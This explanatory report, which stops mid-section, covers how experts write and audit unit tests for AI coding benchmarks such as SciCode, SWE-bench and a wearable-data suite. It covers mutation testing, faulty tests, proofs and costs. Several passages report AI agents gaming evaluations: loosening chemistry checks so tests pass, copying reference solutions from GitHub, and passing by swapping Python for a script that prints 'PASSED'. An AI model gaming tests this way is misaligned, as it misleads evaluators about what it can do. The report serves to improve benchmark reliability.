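With 10,000 shuffles, the standard error is 0.003. If the test allows four standard errors, or 0.012, a correct program fails only about once in 16,000 runs. A program that mistakenly counts differences in only one direction returns about 0.05 and fails. With 100 shuffles, the same rule gives a tolerance of 0.12, and the faulty program passes. The specification should therefore state how many shuffles to use.

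When the right value is unknown, testers can instead check whether the results of many runs satisfy a metamorphic relation. *Testing Scientific Software* calls this statistical metamorphic testing.

### Review by a second expert

A reviewer who only reads the tests may share the author's assumptions. It is better for the reviewer to solve the task from the specification alone, before seeing the expected answers. This reveals both unclear wording and wrong answers, and it produces another independent implementation.

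SciCode's review was more thorough than most. At least two scientists from the same field checked each question, solution and set of domain-specific tests, and a scientist from another field checked whether the question was clear and complete. GPT-4 then tried to solve the problems, and the scientists used its mistakes to improve the tests and wording. Even so, Hu and colleagues later found 192 defects that could make a correct program fail, 150 of which required specialist knowledge to recognise.

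Their own audit relied more on repeating the work. One expert recalculated the expected answers for each problem, and a second tried to reproduce each defect and find fault with the correction. One correction led them to redesign the tests for six later steps of the same problem. But all the reviewers had helped write the paper, and the second expert saw the first one's conclusions, so the two judgements were not independent.

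Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LMR-BENCH*, did use independent reviewers. Their benchmark asks AI agents to rewrite missing functions from the code of language-model research papers. They recruited 30 specialists, and three of them separately examined each paper in a sample to confirm that its unit tests were correct. (They describe a sample of 40 papers, although the benchmark covers only 23.)

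### Running the suite on right and wrong programs

Once the tests agree with the reference solution, the experts should run them on other correct programs. If one fails, the tests require something the specification doesn't. *AInsteinBench* describes a test for PySCF, a quantum chemistry package, that required a calculation to converge within nine iterations. With an AI agent's fix, the calculation reached the correct energy to at least nine decimal places but took about 16 iterations. The original bug report didn't set a limit of nine, so the remedy was to remove that limit from the test.

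The suite also has to reject wrong programs. In *mutation testing*, the tester plants a small fault in a correct program and runs the tests. If at least one test fails, the suite has caught the fault. The mutation score is the share caught:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{faults caught}}{\text{faults planted}}$$

Suppose the suite for `weekly_trend` has four tests. The first three use the steady fall over 28 days, the step from 62 to 60, and a table with 13 readings. The fourth checks that adding five beats to every reading in the steady fall leaves its trend unchanged. The table below lists six planted faults. Its last column gives each faulty program's answer on a possible fifth fixture, the steady fall with no readings in the middle 14 days.

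| Planted fault | Result of the four tests | Answer on the fifth fixture (right answer −0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Divides the days by 8 instead of 7 | Steady fall and step fail | −0.80 |
| Returns `None` for 14 readings as well as for fewer | Step fails | `None` |
| Compares the averages of the first and last weeks | Step fails | −0.70 |
| Fills missing readings with zero | All pass | −0.61 |
| Counts rows instead of dates | All pass | −1.76 |
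| Measures time from the last date instead of the first | All pass | −0.70 |

The four tests catch three of the six faults, a score of 50%. The fifth fixture catches two more and raises the score to 83%. No test can catch the last fault, because measuring time from a different date doesn't change the slope. Testers call such a change an *equivalent mutant*. Leaving it out raises the final score to five out of five.

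The four tests already run every line of the function, yet they miss both faults that involve gaps in the data. *Coverage*, a count of which lines or branches the tests run, is therefore a weaker check. In Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4's tests and the developer's both covered every branch of the small Java programs, except for one generated set that did not run.

A mutation score also depends on which faults the tester plants. The test with 13 readings and the test with five extra beats caught none of the six faults above. But the first would catch a program with no minimum number of readings, and the second would catch one that forces the line through zero.

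Software can plant simple faults automatically. Lian and colleagues swapped arithmetic signs, logical conditions, comparisons, constants and function arguments in 790 bioinformatics functions, which gave them 2,441 faulty versions. Their automatically generated tests caught 2,072 of these, or 84.9%. Most of the rest were equivalent or nearly so, needed unusual inputs to have any effect, or caused errors that the program's own error handling hid. (Some of the detailed scores could not come from a single count, such as 0.875 for a tool with only four faulty versions, so the total may be less exact than it looks.)

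Such changes would produce the first two faults in the table, but probably not the program that counts rows instead of dates. To plant that fault, a tester has to know that wearable data have gaps and that programmers forget about them.

Failed attempts by real models are another good source of test cases. RDKit, a chemistry package, should refuse to build molecules with impossible shapes. *AInsteinBench* describes an AI agent that fixed a bug in RDKit by loosening the limits for all molecules. The fix passed every test because none of them included an impossible molecule.

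### How four benchmarks compare

| Benchmark | Who wrote the tests | How they were checked | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | Scientists in each field | At least two scientists in the field and one from outside it, then trial solutions by GPT-4 | 80 problems with 338 subproblems |
| BioCoder | The benchmark's authors, for functions from existing software; the Rosalind website supplied the cases for its exercises | Reference code run against itself | 2,269 functions and 253 exercises |
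| LMR-BENCH | 12 language-model researchers, with help from language models | Human review, with three specialists for each sampled paper | 28, from 23 papers |
| AInsteinBench | Mostly the maintainers of six scientific packages | Domain experts, who revised tests that were too weak or too strict | 244 |

Close checking tends to limit the number of tasks, which makes scores less precise. The best models tested on LMR-BENCH in 2025, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, solved 12 of its 28 tasks (42.9%), with a standard error of about nine percentage points. BioCoder has 90 times as many tasks, so its sampling error is much smaller, but a larger sample can't correct errors in the reference code.

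Newer models have also beaten most of the published scores. The best result in the AInsteinBench paper, 44.0% for Claude 4.5 Opus, dates from December 2025, so it is not a good guide to what models can do in late 2026.

In 2024, the best model Tian and colleagues tested on SciCode, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 4.6% of the main problems, and the best score with scientists' background notes was 12.3%. Hu and colleagues tested twelve models in June and July 2026, also with the notes. The models solved between 9% and 27% of the main problems on the original benchmark and between 69% and 92% on the corrected version. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 23.4% to 92.2%. Without the notes, the best of the five models tested, GPT-5.5, solved 65.6% of the corrected problems.

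The original scores greatly understated the models' ability, partly because a single faulty subproblem could cause a model to fail an entire problem. The defects can also affect research that uses SciCode for other purposes. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) used SciCode's tests to label programs as correct or defective, then measured how well an AI auditor finds mistakes against those labels. It acknowledges that some programs labeled defective may be correct.

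## When the tests themselves are wrong or incomplete

A *false acceptance* is a wrong program that passes the tests, such as the version of `mean_steps` that dropped days with zero steps. A *false rejection* is a correct program that fails them, as happened with the SciCode tests that required more precision than a computer can provide.

Both errors distort a score. Suppose that a share *p* of a model's programs are correct, and that the tests reject a share *r* of the correct programs and accept a share *a* of the wrong ones. The measured pass rate is then

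$$p(1-r) + (1-p)a$$

If the tests reject 20% of correct programs and accept 10% of incorrect ones, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 73%, and a model that is right 60% of the time scores 52%. The errors lower both scores and shrink the gap between the models from 30 points to 21.

False rejections matter more as models improve, because there are more correct programs to reject. If the tests reject 5% of correct programs and accept no wrong ones, they cause about 5% of the failures of a model that is right half the time, but nearly half the failures of a model that is right 95% of the time. An audit of the tasks that strong models fail is therefore likely to find many faulty tests, even in a fairly good benchmark.

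Tests that catch more incorrect programs can also reject more correct ones. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks from written specifications for 291 tasks. Their checks missed a violation of the specification on 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected a valid program on 15% to 27%. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks caught violations on eight percentage points more tasks than GLM-5.3's, but also rejected valid programs on eight points more, so the two were about equally reliable overall.

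### Requirements missing from the specification

Necula measured how many correct answers a scoring program can reject when the instructions are incomplete. The instructions in the first version of the Eurostat benchmark left out two details that the scoring program checked. In a ranking, each entry had to have its country or category code under the key `code`, but many programs wrote `{"geo": "RO", "value": ...}` instead. The unit also had to be a description such as "million euro", but some programs gave Eurostat's code, `CP_MEUR`. The scoring program marked these answers wrong even when every figure was right.

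Necula then added both details to the instructions and ran the experiment again:

| Condition (90 runs each) | Exactly correct, incomplete instructions | Exactly correct, complete instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 23 (25.6%) | 25 (27.8%) |
| Metadata | 40 (44.4%) | 46 (51.1%) |
| Metadata and error messages | 48 (53.3%) | 69 (76.7%) |

When the details were missing, the best condition got 21 fewer correct answers, a drop of 23.3 percentage points. (The paper gives 23.4, the difference between the rounded percentages.) The two experiments ran on different days, so some of the change could be chance. But when Necula rescored the original programs, accepting the code in a ranking under any key, the score in that condition rose from 53.3% to 74.4%.

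The omission also changed a conclusion of the study. The benefit of allowing retries was statistically significant with complete instructions (*p* = 0.001) but not with incomplete ones (*p* = 0.22).

The same problem affects SWE-bench, a widely used family of benchmarks. Each task gives an AI agent a bug report or feature request from a real open-source project, and hidden tests grade the agent's change to the code, called a patch. The project's developers wrote most of these tests to confirm that their own fix worked, so the tests may require details that are missing from the report or request.

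For example, one bug report says that a date-picking component of Django, a web framework, crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The hidden test passes only if the component returns exactly `"0-0-0"`. A patch that returns the date as typed, as the component already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimated how common overly strict tests are in SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks that engineers had screened for fairness, and in the public part of SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 longer tasks. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as too strict only if both models flagged it. On tasks labelled by earlier audits and results, the pair flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and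 4% of the fair ones.

Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro. The 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks could simply be harder, so this gap doesn't prove that their tests were unfair. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen those tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests for the fix but had broken nothing else. The loosened tests passed 61% of these patches.

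Loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and on four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are probably wrong patches too. If all of the 61% were correct, each leading submission would gain 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks, so the true loss is at most that large.

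An expert who finds an unstated requirement in a test can loosen the test or add the requirement to the specification, but adding too much detail gives away the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) illustrates this with a task to add a function that chooses a language setting. A short hint states the function's name, file and arguments, which the hidden tests rely on. A full hint is thirteen times as long and also names the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise.

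The paper proposes revealing only the new names that pass between the code and its tests. On 131 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, this averaged 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 for a selection modelled on the benchmark's own. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 tasks with the shortest list and 92 to 95 with the longer ones, so the extra names helped little.

The same rule applies to an expert-written suite. The example test for the question about short nights reads `result["short"]` and `result["other"]`, so the docstring has to state those two keys. It doesn't have to mention `shift` or `dropna`, which are ways of computing the answer.

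### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500, but many faulty tests remained. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

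They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of one particular solution. One task asks pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so any solution without a function of that name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one missing root of an equation, but its tests come from a change that fixed three separate problems.
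- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% comes from a difficult subset and is weak evidence about the tasks that o3 solved. The 82 faulty tasks in that subset make up about 16% of the full benchmark. This is a minimum because the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's estimate of 23% is compatible with that minimum.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after another audit. In that audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. In the first review, 200 tasks were judged broken (27.4% of the 731), while the engineers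 judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised this as about 30%.

The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions, which can all cause false rejections, and tests that covered too little of the requested feature, which can cause false acceptances. This last fault was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. Both reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they would have missed faults in the others.

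*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the benchmark's makers had already acknowledged that the tests might reject valid solutions. They responded to the wider problem with a new version in October. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The table counts each task under its main fault.

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
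|---|---|---|
| The grading software or its environment was faulty | 228 | 19 |
| The tests required something the instructions did not state | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions gave away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instructions contradicted the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests covered too little or checked incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 is much higher than OpenAI's estimate, but it includes many changes to the scripts that run the tests, and some of those changes only made the scripts run fewer tests. The total therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the original grades were wrong.

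When Dan and colleagues repaired a task, they required the instructions to state every behaviour the hidden tests check, but not how to implement it. One task asked for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. Under the original instructions, agents had to use an application's folder name if its own name was unreadable, so they returned "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The repair added an instruction to remove ".app". Before each edited task could go into the release, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve it from the edited instructions.

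Some of these repairs greatly changed the results. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. No agent they had tried solved the original versions of 18 of them, but all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the 642 tasks in the new benchmark (99.4%), and other leading systems solve those four.

The new version may still accept wrong programs. One of the two audits covered tasks that strong models had failed, which can reveal tests that are too strict but not tests that are too weak. The other checked for weak tests by comparing the tests with the instructions, without running any code. The engineers discarded tasks with weak tests instead of writing better tests for them.

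*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) objects that OpenAI published its overall findings without identifying the tasks it considered broken, so nobody else can exclude those tasks and recalculate a score. It argues that every leaderboard score should come with the results of any audits, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, and a second score on the tasks that passed review. For the wearable-data suite, the equivalent would be test results listed by suite and a record of who checked each test.

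### Leaked solutions

A model can also pass because it has seen the answer. To measure this on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, with 15 turns to try different approaches. All three could reproduce details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one task from a short piece of its description, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from the task's ID alone.

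Leaks and unfair tests make each other worse. One task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, but the task description doesn't give that name. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django. A better programmer who hadn't seen that version would probably have failed, so the score on such a task measures memory.

An agent with internet access can look up the answer during the test. In one trial of SWE-bench Pro, a leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. According to Dan and colleagues, the model still passed only 237 of those tasks when they blocked access to GitHub. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after it found models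 copying solutions from the projects' histories.

A copied solution is usually a correct program, so the test is right to pass it, but the pass isn't evidence that the model could solve a new problem. Some other tricks make tests accept incorrect code. Dan and colleagues showed that, under the original setup, an agent could pass without changing any source code by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED". They now apply each patch to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests there.

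Leakage is unlikely to explain the scores in the health agent preprint, because the benchmark was new. The benchmark is now public, so a future model may have trained on it. An evaluator could check by writing a few new questions of the same kind and comparing the model's scores on the old and new questions.

### Possible faults in the published wearable-data tests

The preprint by Heydari and colleagues prints three tests for the question about short nights, and each may reject correct programs.

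The test with five days of data requires the function to return one exact sentence. That is fair if the docstring supplies the sentence. If the docstring only specifies a message about insufficient data, a program that words the message differently fails, as the Django patches did. It is safer to return a fixed value such as `None` and let another part of the system write the message.

The other two tests check the choice of statistical test, and their printed code appears to contain mistakes. One test seems to take one fixture as input but refer to a different one by name. In pytest, a common Python testing tool, a test can use only the fixtures it requests. The second name would refer to the function that creates the data, or be undefined, so every program would fail, even a correct one.

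The code that generates the random sleep data also appears not to set a mean, in which case NumPy uses zero. With a standard deviation of 60 minutes, for example, almost no night would reach the four-hour limit. The group of longer nights would then be nearly empty, and a correct program would report insufficient data instead of running the t-test that the unit test checks for.

These may be printing errors, because running the reference solution once would have exposed tests that it could not pass. Anyone can check by comparing the printed code with the released benchmark. Even if the errors are in the benchmark itself, two impossible tests out of 173 would lower each system's pass rate by at most 1.2 percentage points and leave the gap between them almost unchanged.

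### A disputed rule for choosing a statistical test

A test can also perfectly match a specification that requires a disputed method. The plan for the short-nights question uses a normality check to choose between a t-test and a Mann-Whitney U test. Many introductory courses teach this rule, but many statisticians advise against it.

The rule has some practical advantages. A few extreme days can dominate an average, but the Mann-Whitney test is much less sensitive to them. Fixing the rule in advance also stops an analyst from running both tests and reporting whichever gives the lower p-value. An automated system needs some rule for choosing a test, since no statistician looks at each user's data.

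One objection is that normality checks work worst when they are most needed. In a small sample, they often miss a serious departure from normality. In a large sample, they detect departures that hardly affect the t-test, because that test relies on the averages being roughly normal, and averages of many values usually are. *Skewness*, a measure of lopsidedness, is 0 for a normal distribution and 2 for an exponential one. For the average of *n* exponential values, it falls to

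$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The published fixture has 1,000 days and about 330 short nights, which gives a skewness of only 0.11. A t-test would work well on these data, but the suite marks it as wrong.

The two tests also measure different things, which is why they gave different results in the earlier example with one long hike. Critics argue that the choice between them should depend on what the user wants to know rather than the shape of the data.

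Finally, the rule checks for normality but ignores unequal variation, which can do more damage. The standard t-test assumes that both groups vary equally. Suppose a user has 30 short nights and 300 longer ones, that their average steps don't really differ, and that daily steps have a standard deviation of 4,000 after short nights and 2,000 after the others. The real standard error of the difference is

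$$\sqrt{\frac{4000^2}{30}+\frac{2000^2}{300}} \approx 739$$

The standard t-test combines the two groups' variation into a single estimate, about 431, which mostly reflects the larger group. It therefore finds a significant difference about 25% of the time when none exists, instead of 5%, even if both groups are normally distributed. Welch's t-test avoids this by estimating each group's variation separately. Many statisticians recommend it as the default, but a program that used it and reported its name might fail the suite.

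The evidence favours the critics on the statistics. The suite's tests are still valid for their stated purpose of checking whether code follows a given plan. To measure whether a model chooses good statistical methods, the experts would have to accept several methods or check the result's accuracy on data with a known difference.

### Expert disagreement and the use of rubrics

Heydari and colleagues had data scientists rate the analysis plans with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a reviewer scores by reading the work. The raters agreed poorly on whether a statistical test was needed (Bennett's S = 0.127).

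*Bennett's S* measures how much more often raters agree than they would by guessing. If *P* is the share of cases in which two raters agree and *k* is the number of possible answers, then

$$S = \frac{P - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

The value is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than random guessing. For a yes-or-no question, 0.127 means that two raters agreed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If "not applicable" was a third option, it means they agreed about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

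Other measures estimate chance agreement from how often the raters used each answer, which can give odd results when one answer is much more common. Suppose two raters judge 100 plans. Both say yes to 90, and they disagree on the other ten, with each rater saying no to five. Bennett's S is 0.8. Cohen's kappa, the best-known alternative, is slightly below zero, because two people who each say yes 95% of the time would agree on about 90 plans by chance. S, by contrast, can look high just because nearly every case has the same answer, which makes a value as low as 0.127 more striking.

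The disagreement matters for the unit tests because somebody had to decide what each plan required before the test writers started. Once a plan calls for a Mann-Whitney test, the unit test gives the same result every time, and that consistency can hide that experts might not have agreed on the plan.

Unit tests suit tasks where experts agree on the right output and a program can check for it. A rubric is more suitable for work that can be good in many ways, such as an analysis plan or an explanation of results. With a rubric, reviewers can give credit for a sensible method nobody anticipated, but the scores depend on the reviewer. If experts disagree about a criterion, they should settle the disagreement or report it, because neither unit tests nor rubrics can resolve it.

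A rubric can also catch errors in code that the tests miss. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task to stop Django from adding fields from a table's default sort order to the grouping in database queries. The hidden tests used only the default order. A rubric criterion about queries that specify their own sort order caught a fault that those tests missed.

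### Untested behaviour and the case for proofs

Even a test suite with no mistakes leaves most inputs untested, and SWE-bench doesn't run all the tests it could. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed in the original fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that the project's other tests would have caught.

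A program can differ from the reference solution in untested ways and still be correct. *TestJack* (2026) divides the reference solution's untested behaviour into what the task states, what it implies and what is incidental. A correct program must do what the task states but need not reproduce incidental behaviour. Implied requirements are harder to judge because careful readers can disagree about them. In the short-nights question, the plan states the 30-day minimum, and the number of decimal places in the average is probably incidental. Whether a nap should count towards a night's sleep could be an implied requirement.

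Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that adding tests can never fully solve this problem. They propose that benchmarks also require a *formal specification* (a precise mathematical statement of what the code must do) and a proof that the code meets it for every input. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step.

Part of their argument is statistical. If a program is wrong on a share ε of inputs, the chance that it passes *k* randomly chosen tests is

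$$(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. A 95% chance of catching the error would require about 30,000 tests. An expert can do much better by choosing inputs where mistakes are likely. If the mistake concerns the 30-day minimum, one fixture with 29 short nights can test for it as well as thousands of random tables. Amrollahi and colleagues accept this, but reply that experts can only target errors they anticipate. They cite a search function in Java's standard library that failed on extremely long lists. Nobody noticed for nearly a decade because no test list was long enough.

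They also argue on logical grounds that no finite suite can guarantee correctness when there are more possible inputs than tests. For any input the suite leaves out, somebody could write a program that is wrong on that input and right on all the others. A proof can guarantee correctness because it covers every possible input.

This argument is sound, and it makes Dijkstra's point about testing more precise. But neither the argument nor the paper's experiment shows how often good tests accept wrong programs in practice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for 189 small tasks in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and 142 of them passed the tests. With up to 50 attempts at each proof, the model proved 29 of those 142 correct and none wrong. The other 113 remained undecided, and Amrollahi and colleagues agree that most are probably correct. The experiment shows how hard it was for that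 model to write proofs, and stronger models would probably settle more cases.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) gives more direct evidence that tests let errors through. Agents fixed real software problems using a specification in structured English. Patches that passed every hidden test but behaved differently from the reference fix made up 17.8 percentage points of the agents' pass rate. When the agents wrote their own specifications, this figure was 27.0 points with structured English and 0.1 with formal specifications.

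#### A proof needs the right specification

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so an expert still has to check that the specification is correct. One of Amrollahi and colleagues' own examples shows how easily a specification can be inadequate. A SymPy function was supposed to list every way to rearrange a sequence so that no item stays in its original place. The faulty version compared each rearrangement with the sorted sequence instead of the original, so when given 1, 0, it accepted 1, 0, in which nothing had moved.

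Amrollahi and colleagues' formal specification requires every accepted rearrangement to differ from the original in every position, which correctly rules out the faulty version. But a function that accepts nothing also meets the specification, and could come with a valid proof. They left this gap deliberately because they wanted to target one particular bug. A complete specification would also require the function to accept every valid rearrangement. A test suite has the same weakness if a program can pass it by never giving an answer.

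Language models can't yet be relied on to write these specifications unaided. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems that it specified incorrectly. It wrote incorrect formal specifications for 245 programming problems. For 187 of these, the researchers were able to check whether it could solve the problem in ordinary code, and it solved 153. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement and an incorrect program. The models produced a specification that matched the requirement and exposed the mistake only about a quarter of the time.

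Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that proofs don't eliminate errors in specifications, and they want human experts to review each specification when building a benchmark. They argue that this is easier than reviewing tests, because a specification contains the whole requirement in one place while a test suite contains only examples of it. That may be true for a mathematical function, but a data scientist who doesn't read Lean would probably find it easier to check a table of five days with an expected answer. Proofs about ordinary data analysis would also need formal descriptions of libraries such as pandas and SciPy, whose code is far larger than the functions in these experiments.

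For the question about short nights, a proof could guarantee that a program gives no answer whenever either group has fewer than 30 days. It couldn't establish that 30 is a sensible minimum, or which night's sleep each row of the table contains. If the specification has the dates wrong, a program that matches sleep to the wrong day can still have a valid proof.

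## What an expert test suite costs

Building the wearable-data suite took 75 hours for 25 tasks and 173 tests, or three hours per task and about 26 minutes per test. Heydari and colleagues report one total for the specifications, reference solutions and tests, so 26 minutes is not the time it takes to add one more test to a finished task.

Once the suite exists, running it on a new program takes almost no effort, whereas a person who grades code has to read every new program. Whether the suite is worth 75 hours therefore depends mainly on how often people use it.

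### What the 75 hours may leave out

Heydari and colleagues do not mention any time for recruiting the experts, reviewing their tests or repairing faults found later. The experts also started from finished analysis plans. The 25 plans came from a collection that ten data scientists had already spent 47 hours rating. Adding all 47 hours would bring the total to 122, or nearly five per task, though the ratings also had other uses.

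Upkeep adds to the cost, since a new version of a library can change the reference outputs, as happened with SciCode. Few projects publish these costs. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), which covers robotics benchmarks, notes that most papers give no comparable budgets or hours. It also lists less visible costs, including checking that tasks are solvable, licensing, replacing hidden tests and redoing early work when a fault is found late.

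### Hours in other projects

Three other benchmarks report the hours spent, but for different kinds of work. *ORCA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models translate data-science code between libraries, for example from pandas to the database language SQL. LMR-BENCH's annotators first had to get the code from each research paper running. *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) started with software tasks that already had tests, and its experts marked the parts of the code that a programmer needs to see to resolve each issue.

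| Project | What the experts produced | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Wearable-data suite | A specification, a reference solution and about seven tests | 3 hours per task |
| ORCA, 1,600 short tasks | A translation of existing code, with tests | 20 minutes per task, plus 15 for checking |
| ORCA, 200 whole projects | The same for a complete analysis | 1.5 hours per task, plus 1 for checking |
| LMR-BENCH | A working environment, instructions and about three tests per task | About 5 hours per paper |
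| ContextBench | Marked sections of code, but no tests | About 40 minutes per issue |

The ORCA times add up to 1,433 hours, close to the reported total of about 1,400, so the total seems to exclude the annotators' entrance quiz, training workshop and trial tasks, as well as any work on tasks that Li and colleagues later discarded. The short tasks were quick partly because the annotators started with working code, so they could see what the translation had to do, while the wearable-data experts had only a written plan.

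LMR-BENCH's figure of five hours per paper comes to about four hours per task, because its 23 papers yielded 28 tasks. Yan and colleagues don't make clear whether the five hours include the later checks by three specialists.

The 40 minutes reported in ContextBench suggests how long an expert needs just to find the relevant code in a large project. The time ranged from 20 minutes to an hour and a half. Anyone writing tests for such a project would also have to find that code, but the figure doesn't include the time spent writing tests.

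Tasks in large software projects can take far more time. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) cites a figure of over 40 hours of maintainers' time per task for FrontierCode, a human-written benchmark. Three hours is a reasonable guide for a self-contained function with a clear plan, but not for a change to a large program.

### What specialists earn

Li and colleagues paid $24 an hour to annotators with five to ten years in data science, the same range of experience as the wearable-data experts. At that rate, 75 hours would cost $1,800.

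Commercial rates are mostly higher. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI work, claimed an average rate of $86 an hour on its website. Its listings ranged from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. For coding and software evaluation, AITraining.jobs, a job board that earns referral fees, gives a typical range of $35 to $140 and a median of $60 on 5 December, based on 221 advertised rates (*AI Training Coding Jobs*, 2026). One of its listings, *Geophysics Expert*, offers $80 to $90 an hour to design and review benchmarks based on mineral exploration data, which is similar to writing an expert test suite.

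The 75 hours would cost $4,500 at $60 an hour, $6,450 at $86, and $11,250 at $150. These are advertised rates, and a buyer who hires through a platform probably also pays a fee. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the best-paying platform typically offers 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

AI companies also buy tasks that can be checked automatically to train their models, so evaluators probably compete with them for the same specialists. In a newsletter post for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments.

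### When a suite pays for itself

Suppose a suite takes *F* hours to write and nothing to rerun. The alternative is for people to grade the programs by hand. If each evaluation produces *m* programs, *k* people grade each one, and each grading takes *g* hours, the two methods cost the same after

$$n = \frac{F}{m \times k \times g}$$

evaluations. An evaluation here means scoring one set of programs from one system, so comparing two models counts as two.

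The health agent project gives a rough value for *g*, since its data scientists made 354 ratings of analysis plans in 47 hours, or about eight minutes per rating. At that speed, one person could grade 25 programs in 3.3 hours. With the project's average of about 2.5 raters per plan, grading would take 8.3 person-hours. The 75-hour suite would break even after about 23 evaluations with one rater, or nine with 2.5.

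Grading code differs from rating a plan, though, because a strict inequality or a shifted date can be harder to notice in a program than in a paragraph of text. Yan and colleagues give a more comparable figure of about ten minutes to evaluate one piece of code. At that rate, the suite would break even after 18 evaluations with one rater per program, or seven with 2.5 raters per program.

Heydari and colleagues scored at least six sets of programs, from Gemini, a GPT model and a Claude model, each with and without the agent's design. If each rater spent eight minutes per program, grading these by hand would have taken about 20 hours with one rater per program, or 50 with an average of 2.5. By the time *Nature* published the paper, the suite had probably saved less time than it took to build. The time saved would have just matched the time spent if three people had each needed ten minutes to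 grade every program.

In another evaluation from the same project, five clinicians spent 77 hours comparing health summaries that two systems had written for 30 people. The unit tests took about as long to write, but they can be reused on new systems, while adding a third system to the summary comparison would require a new round of grading.

Human grading would also require some of the 75 hours, since graders need specifications too. If writing the specification took one of the three hours per task, the tests would add only 50 hours. The break-even point would then fall from 23 evaluations to 15 with one rater, and from nine to six with 2.5 raters.

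Generating the programs also costs money. One run of DeepSeek-R1 on ORCA's 1,600 short tasks cost $2.66, while *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) estimates that one run of its 77 long tasks costs between $285 and $30,581, depending on the model. This expense doesn't change the break-even point, because human graders need the same programs, but it can limit how often anyone uses a suite.

The calculation also assumes that both methods judge programs equally well. In LMR-BENCH, human graders often accepted the logic of unfamiliar but plausible solutions even when the output was wrong. Tests that covered the right inputs would catch such errors, but people can notice faults that no test covers.

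A language model can also do the grading. Heydari and colleagues used the experts' plan ratings to develop and check an automatic rater, whose scores agreed well with the experts' (intraclass correlation 0.838, where 1 is perfect agreement). The 47 hours of rating, like the hours spent writing tests, were therefore needed only once. Compared with such a rater, a test suite saves little or no expert time on later evaluations, so the argument for using one depends on its accuracy.

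### What changes the break-even point

Each row of the table changes one or two assumptions. The estimates assume eight minutes per grading, except in the last row, and three hours to rewrite a faulty task, the same as to write it originally.

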